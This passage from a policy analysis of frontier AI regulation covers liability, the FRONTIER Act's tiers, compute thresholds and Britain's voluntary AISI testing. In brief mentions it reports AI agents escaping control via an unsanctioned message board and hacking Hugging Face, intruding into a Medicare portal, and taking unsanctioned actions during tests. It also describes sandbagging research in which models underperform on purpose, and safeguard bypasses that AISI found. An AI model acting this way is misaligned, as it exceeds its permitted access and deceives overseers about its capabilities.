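Courts can also discipline developers by making them pay for harm. Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injury, almost certainly already covers some harms from AI. It requires no new agency, and judges can respond to injuries that have happened.

Ball thinks liability suits many uses of AI but would govern frontier development badly. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. Only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any.

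Ball also objects to holding developers responsible for what their customers do, since nobody can sue a phone company when a fraudster uses the phone. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company cannot keep fraud off its lines, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for misuse on its own servers. Ball lists both among the tasks developers should take on.

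The main weakness of liability is that it applies only after harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit encourages care beforehand, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

The March framework would weaken this alternative further, because it says states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It also preserves states' general laws, so it is unclear whether victims could still sue for damages. If they could not, the White House would have ruled out both a new regulator and much of the liability that might have taken its place.

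### Ball's competing private regulators

Ball's own proposal would reward developers for meeting private safety standards by protecting them from some lawsuits. A legislature would create a commission to license private organisations, each with its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and which one. Each organisation would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards. Victims could not bring tort claims against a certified developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

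Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account. The victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so a company whose model escaped during testing and broke into another firm's systems could still face a lawsuit.

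Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost and method, and perhaps to specialise, with one for open-weight models. The idea draws on a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than government, including AI that helps check other AI. He also thinks companies would trust these bodies with secrets they would keep from a regulator.

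Developers might choose whichever organisation has the loosest requirements. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of an organisation that neglects its duties, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful company would then have good reason to avoid a lax organisation, because another member's disaster could cost it that protection.

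Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it would be hardest to use against an organisation that certified most of the industry, where it would matter most. Revoking that organisation's licence would punish careful developers along with careless ones, so the commission might hesitate, much as governments hesitate to let a very large bank fail. A developer might also accept a small chance of losing protection in exchange for cheaper audits every year. It would be easier to fine a negligent organisation than to revoke its licence.

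Developers may also choose not to join Ball's scheme. A developer that does not fear lawsuits can stay out, and none would need to join if Congress gave every developer the same protection unconditionally, as a broad reading of the March framework implies. The House draft avoids this problem by requiring private audits of large developers. Ball's scheme would also leave some victims with nobody rich enough to compensate them. He suggests that lawmakers could limit full protection to smaller harms, such as those under $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise.

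Even this scheme needs a new public body, a commission that could investigate private organisations and revoke their licences. Ball would not give it broad power to make rules, so that it could not become the central regulator he opposes.

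## How tiers and automatic triggers assign duties

A developer could stay out of Ball's scheme if it did not fear lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar kind of private assessor, but only for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The details below come from the July text.

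### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A developer comes under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its other duties depend on how much it and its affiliates have earned, and how much they have spent on AI development, over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
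|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

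Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million for each day they continue. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He wanted smaller companies to spend their time building technology.

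The upper tiers differ most in what an outsider checks. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while a very large developer's assessor also checks whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two checks to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument.

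Duties can rise without a new law because, under the bill, each developer's tier is recalculated on the first day of every month. Once the system is running, a company that passes both top thresholds in mid-March would move into the "very large" tier on April 1 and have until June 30 to hire an assessor.

The bill also closes the gap in California's incident reporting. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed that July would probably qualify. But the July text does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it stopped within minutes.

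### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold. These are their totals for the past 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Tier under the July text | Tier if either amount were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $9 billion | $14 billion | Very large | Very large |
| Birch | $300 million | $2 billion | Large | Large |
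| Cedar | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer | Very large |

Cedar spends six times as much as Birch but has fewer duties. It passes the spending test for the top tier, but a developer must also pass the revenue test, and Cedar fails that even for the middle tier. It would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. It would have to publish a report only when it made a model available to others. If it used its models only for its own research, it might never publish one, and the government might not learn of its work until something went wrong.

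King noticed this loophole and wants a developer to count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending test. That would put Cedar in the top tier, but also a retailer with $6 billion in revenue that had trained a single frontier model for $200 million. A test based on spending alone would include Cedar and leave out the retailer. California's SB 53 would also miss Cedar, because it uses revenue alone to decide which developers are large.

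### Independent verification organisations

The bill calls the top tier's assessors independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it would use and how it would keep them up to date. A very large developer would choose a licensed organisation and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the organisation would send its findings to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

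The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no numbers for this test. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same model because only one expects it to speed up medical research.

If an assessor finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor then has a week to judge whether that is enough. The July text would penalise a company for withholding records or failing to respond, but not for rejecting the advice. Later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Until then, the main pressure on companies would come from publishing a redacted report.

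Assessors could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give them a good reason to report problems. But under this bill, victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed assessor unless they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Ball would instead shield developers from some lawsuits.

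King expects competition to improve assessors' work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. He also says developers will avoid assessors that charge more, which is less reassuring because a thorough assessment costs more than a quick one. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether assessors remain independent.

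A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the assessors, receive the reports and write the detailed rules. Within 180 days this official would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the licensing rules and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require new disclosures. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official without Senate confirmation. The July text authorises no money for the office except registration fees, which would cover only the cost of registration.

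A slow or underfunded office would delay the bill's strictest regular duty, which is for very large developers to hire an assessor. They would not have to do so until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation with room for clients. If no organisation ever qualified, the top tier would have the same duties as the middle one.

### The emergency power

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

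The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

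No court could review an order until it became final, except on constitutional claims, so a model could be off the market for about six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. Under ARI's version, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This may not have prevented the June export controls on Anthropic's models, because a department that gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users, might still be able to rely on export law.

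Cedar's models would be subject to emergency orders too, but the Secretary would be much less likely to get a warning about them. Only very large developers have to hire assessors, who must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. For other developers, the government would mostly depend on what the companies report about themselves.

### What changed from the June draft

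The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. According to LawAI, Trahan said the announcement of the Mythos model's cyber capabilities had motivated her to join him.

The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered topics like the workforce and fraud. It defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that even an ordinary frontier developer had to meet a minimum revenue. Cedar would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer under the draft, but the July text requires Cedar to report incidents and cuts the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

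Other parts became weaker. The draft would have given CAISI a central role and a much larger budget, but the July text does not mention CAISI. It also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections, although it lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could use that channel but would get no new protection from being fired for using it.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, caused the most controversy. The draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years and could have displaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, King reports.

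The July text is narrower but has no expiry date. It would override state duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. California's whistleblower rules might also survive, since employment protection is not among the three areas.

The text doesn't make it entirely clear whether existing state laws would survive. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and King describes it as overriding new state rules. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The text also doesn't say that states would get their powers back if a court struck down the federal duties, so companies could be left with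 neither federal nor state rules.

The changes won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the July version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

### What a threshold can measure

A law can sort developers by how much computing power they use, how big they are, or what their models can do. The FRONTIER Act uses the first two.

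Training compute is a practical trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, so duties can apply before a dangerous model exists. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as much compute, about 1.25 × 10^25, and fall well below a 10^26 threshold. The European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 only delays this problem.

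King objects that the Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but never lower it. The restriction is odd because the bill requires the official to take better algorithms into account, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

Developers can also get more capability without more training compute by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, or by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The bill's definition of training compute doesn't mention the computing power used to produce those outputs, so a developer could try to leave it out of the total.

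A trigger based on company size avoids some of these problems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover a developer as a whole, and suggest a trigger based on annual spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion. Poor security and reckless internal use are failings of a company and may have little to do with any one model. A spending threshold would also still cover the leading developers if they stopped relying on ever larger training runs. It would miss a small team that built something dangerous cheaply, and a government may have trouble finding out what a foreign company spends.

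Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold through accounting. A draft statute by Ball counts spending recognised under standard US accounting rules and mainly attributable to frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act counts AI development spending however a company records it, which makes the threshold harder to avoid. But read literally, the Act's definition of an affiliate covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a developer might argue that a subsidiary it owns directly doesn't count.

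Measured capability is closest to what people worry about. Hassabis would use it to decide which models need review, and King suggests that the FRONTIER Act could also cover models that score high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. This would catch a dangerous model that cost little to train. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability threshold comes too late to govern the start of training. It also misses any danger that nobody has written a test for.

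Test scores can also be misleading. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on others. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could do the same.

Since each measure misses something different, a law is safer if meeting any one of several measures is enough to place a developer in the upper tiers. The FRONTIER Act instead requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a developer that fails either one is not covered.

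### If-then commitments and Aguirre's tiers

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explained the basic form of a capability trigger in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay release or even development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help and thieves could not steal the model.

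People who disagree about the future can support the same commitment. Someone who thinks an AI ability is decades away gives up little by agreeing to safeguards that apply only when it arrives. But a company can withdraw its own commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow the danger thresholds in their frameworks, though they would still choose those thresholds, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

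Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to set the conditions. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
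| Strong in two | Register with the government | Independent audits and an approved case that the risk of major harm is low enough |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Much stronger safety guarantees, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Above 10^27 training operations, or 10^20 operations per second when running | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

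Aguirre counted GPT-4 as strong only in generality. A successor that could also carry out long tasks without supervision would move up a tier, and no legislature would have to vote. The OpenAI models that escaped in July arguably had all three strengths, so under this scheme the company would have needed approval before training them.

That example also shows how hard the scheme would be to apply. Before anyone could test a model, officials would have to decide whether it needed approval, relying on a forecast. Companies would have an incentive to forecast that their next model would be only moderately autonomous. The compute limits avoid this dispute, but they become outdated, as all compute thresholds do.

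### What makes a trigger work

A trigger needs a reliable test, someone with enough access to run it, and a response prepared in advance. Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. It would make more sense for a flag from such a test to bring in more testers automatically than to take the model off the market.

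The main weakness of Trump's June order is that a company can decline to submit its model, however good the officials' cyber test is. The FRONTIER Act gives assessors much better access, but only at very large developers. Cedar could run the same test on its own models and keep the result private unless it amounted to a critical safety incident.

The bill's response is only partly automatic. A developer's revenue and spending move it into a higher tier regardless of what officials want, but when an assessor reports an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary can choose whether to issue an order. This discretion protects developers from false alarms, but it also allows the Secretary not to act on an accurate report.

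Triggers also have to leave companies time to prepare. If a company needs a year to secure a model against theft, and models go from worrying to dangerous in six months, a trigger set at the worrying level comes six months too late. Lawmakers would have to set it lower, at a point where many people would still see no danger.

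## Can an agency learn enough without legal powers? The British record

Any trigger based on what a model can do depends on somebody being able to test the model. Since 2023 Britain has tried to test models without a law that makes companies cooperate. It founded an expert agency first, and ministers said binding duties would come later. By early December 2026 the agency had tested dozens of models, but developers still had no general duty to let it test theirs.

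### A voluntary start

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The principles had no legal force at first, but ministers expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have due regard to them after a trial period. That duty would have applied to regulators and not to AI companies, so even this second stage would not have given anyone the right to inspect a frontier model.

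The government's priorities soon changed. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, later told a Lords committee that the white paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He said that much of the government's effort since then had gone into the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of technical experts with £100 million in initial funding, and the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. At the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

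In February 2024 the government said every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured. It thought binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks or quickly become outdated. That May, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed that leaving AI to sector regulators was right for the time being, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate.

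This was a staged plan, but nobody specified what would count as a mature understanding of the risks or who would decide that Britain had reached it.

### What AISI learned

AISI is large for a body of its kind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it had more than 100 technical staff (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies a budget of about $80 million a year. The Cabinet Office calls it the best-funded institute of its type in the world, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, Narayan told an MP who had asked about making such tests compulsory (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

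AISI published its most striking result on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practice attacks. AISI had hardened this one and planted no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and a typical successful attack by the newer model cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

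The test made the attack easier in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so the test shows what the models can do but not what an ordinary user could get them to do. Customers can't switch off those safeguards, so AISI needed OpenAI's help. This was much better access than Whittlestone and Clark had in mind when they proposed that governments monitor AI as ordinary customers.

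AISI also learned from tests that went wrong. In August 2026 it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI changed its testing rules and described the incident as evidence of "a shift in the risk landscape". The incident showed that a model can cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse it, and that a government tester can allow this to happen.

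AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange that month in which a peer said AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. A developer can fix a weakness before launch or limit who gets access, so a release after a bad finding is not necessarily reckless. But AISI could not have made Anthropic wait until the agency was satisfied with any fix.

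In late November AISI said that current safety methods across the field have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Britain was waiting to understand the risks better before legislating, AISI already understands one of them fairly well.

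### What AISI could not see

AISI had trouble getting access to models from the start. In 2024, MPs found that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access.

The government has been reluctant to say which companies cooperate. An MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in a second answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. Some secrecy protects companies' launch plans, but once a model is on the market there is little reason to keep the answer secret, and doing so mostly protects companies that refused early access.

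Access got much worse in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American officials to review the models first "because they're American companies". The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico, reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that the companies did not object and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

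British ministers spent weeks trying to restore access, at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By October 11 the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI resumed testing with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but companies can release a model in less time. The interruption also showed that AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as the companies.

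AISI has even less assurance about what happens before a model is ready for release. No British law entitles it to learn how a company trained a model, or to inspect a model that the company uses only internally. AISI also had no right to be told that OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, after coordinating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

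Even the developer may not know about an incident for some time. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A duty to report incidents would therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor what agents are doing.

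Parliament has also had difficulty getting information from AISI. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had left its meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI, but no founding statute specifies what AISI itself must report.

### The second stage that kept moving

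Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within a year. It would have made the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and given AISI more independence from ministers. The bill was close to the plan in which voluntary review later becomes compulsory.

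The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and they later talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The minister Feryal Clark was asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by the regulators that already oversee each field, repeating the white paper's approach. Work on compulsory testing before release lapsed in 2026.

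Criticism in Parliament continued in June 2026. In a debate on a private bill to regulate AI, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and scattered responsibility for technology policy across government, as the journalist James Ball (2026) describes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. He also gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In September Narayan told the business committee that he was considering the full range of possible interventions. Soon afterwards, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence,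 because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid it from training models. Narayan's argument would be of limited use even if it were right, because the models that worry ministers come from abroad. The picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

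Narayan made a better argument on October 12, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate of four people to cover thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

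The history supports him on expertise, but it is a poor precedent for AISI in its current form. The 1833 Act that created the inspectors also let them enter mills without the owner's consent and make rules that owners had to obey.

A week later, on October 19, the government sought some powers of this kind by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government presented the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Narayan had earlier said ministers were looking at how to identify and report near misses, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves out.

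The new clause might reach much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction them if they refuse. For example, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith objects that the government introduced such a large power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it.

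Unlike the compute and revenue thresholds in American laws, this trigger would cover a developer because an essential service relied on its model, however little the model cost to train. But a company could build and use a dangerous model internally without any essential service depending on it, and the clause might then give AISI no help.

The government has since moved away from a wider law. On November 30 Burnham set out four principles, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to legislation, according to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Shehab Khan, 2026). On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory, warning on the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter,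 2026).

### Ten gaps

Reynolds was answering a case that a cross-party committee of MPs had made less than three weeks earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, praised AISI's "invaluable work" but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. The MPs found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does.

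The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It did not group them, but five concern what the government can find out and five concern what it can do.

| Gaps in finding out | Gaps in acting |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to get access to models | No definition of which harms and risks are acceptable |
| No independent check on companies' safety claims | Too few controls on training, containment and internal use |
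| No requirement for evidence of safety before release | No power to restrict or halt deployment |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Too few ways to hold companies liable and compensate victims |

People who want to study AI first might expect the right-hand column to be unfinished after three years, since they deliberately postpone those decisions. The left-hand column is more damaging to their case because it consists of powers a government would want in order to study AI properly, and most of them set no standard for how safe a model must be.

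The committee also wanted a statutory regulator separate from AISI. It argued that elected government, answerable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. AISI's scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but they cannot determine from that estimate how much risk is acceptable in return for better medicines or higher productivity.

Other parliamentarians had reached similar conclusions. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

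The MPs argue in *Guardrails for growth* that AI will make Britain richer only if people and businesses trust it enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. Reynolds, however, fears that rules will keep the best models out of Britain. Both could be right, since rules could increase trust in AI and still keep some models out.

### Whether companies would still cooperate

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that companies cooperate with AISI because it does not regulate them. A company can show AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and discuss the model's flaws, without giving evidence to an agency that might fine the company. If AISI gained the power to punish, lawyers might review every document before AISI saw it, and engineers might stop talking freely. A company legally required to cooperate could do only what the law required, which might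 be less than it does now.

The risk is real: Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise engineers not to put possible faults in writing. AISI would find it hard to test a model's underlying abilities without the developers' help.

But lacking regulatory powers has not been enough to secure companies' cooperation. AISI had none in 2024, when some developers withheld their models, or in September 2026, when Anthropic did so. A less obvious drawback of relying on goodwill is that a government's advisers are likely to become close to the companies. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak at the Bletchley Park summit and later advised another prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The case involved ARIA rather than AISI, and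 there is no evidence that it affected AISI's tests.

The committee's separate regulator would partly answer this objection, because AISI could continue to test models and advise companies while another body set the rules and imposed penalties. Britain has a similar split in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to learn from them and another regulates airlines. The investigators do not assign blame, but they can legally demand evidence. AISI could likewise have a right of access without the power to fine a developer for what it finds.

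Even if AISI and the regulator were separate, it would be hard to decide which findings AISI should share. Companies would treat the two bodies as one if AISI passed on everything, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary test results confidential but require AISI to report any severe danger that the developer had not fixed.

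Reynolds's warning is about a different kind of access, that of British customers. Smith, who shares his concern, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction, but a frontier AI law cannot explain the British figure because Britain had no such law. The 4-point gap between Britain and the EU is more relevant, though it could also reflect European privacy and competition rules.

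Britain's dependence does limit what it can demand. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A developer that disliked a British testing law could stop selling there, and Washington might take its side. But Britain can lose access to models even without such a law. The June export controls cut off British users of Anthropic's models too. In September, a British legal duty to submit models might also have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House's request, which was not legally binding.

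### The evidence that is missing

Britain's experience is good evidence that a skilled agency can learn a lot about the models companies let it test. It is much weaker evidence about whether compulsory access would have produced more, because Britain did not pass Kyle's bill and so the two approaches can't be compared there. Most countries also could not expect to do as well as Britain. AISI started early and had an unusually large budget, and a later or poorer agency might not get the same attention from companies.

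The most useful missing figure is the number of frontier models that AISI did not test before launch. If AISI tested 30 models, the voluntary system would be doing well if developers had released 32, but missing half if they had released 60. Some months after each release, the government could publish whether AISI had early access, for how many days, and whether that included a version without safeguards, all without revealing a company's secrets.

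It would help even more to have a similar record of whether the developer fixed each serious weakness AISI reported, delayed the release or went ahead anyway. If developers nearly always fixed serious problems, there would be less need for a power to block releases. Several releases that went ahead despite such problems, without explanation, would considerably strengthen the case for a regulator.

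If the October clause becomes law and ministers use it, researchers could also test the claim about cooperation by comparing how much access companies gave AISI before and after officials gained the power to inspect them. If companies began to share only what the law required, Reynolds's side would have much better evidence than it has now. If access stayed the same or improved, Britain's caution would have brought little benefit. The comparison would be imperfect, since a change in the political mood in Washington could affect access more than the clause did.

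## Do binding rules follow a first stage? Evidence from earlier technologies

The AI bill that British ministers had promised was about a year overdue by early December 2026. The second stage has taken much longer for other technologies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took nine years to turn voluntary reporting on nanomaterials into a legal duty. Congress founded a federal railway commission in 1887 but did not let it set rates until 1906. American companies could sell most new medicines without any evidence of safety until 1938. The wait was shorter for British embryology, at more than five years.

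### Human embryos in Britain

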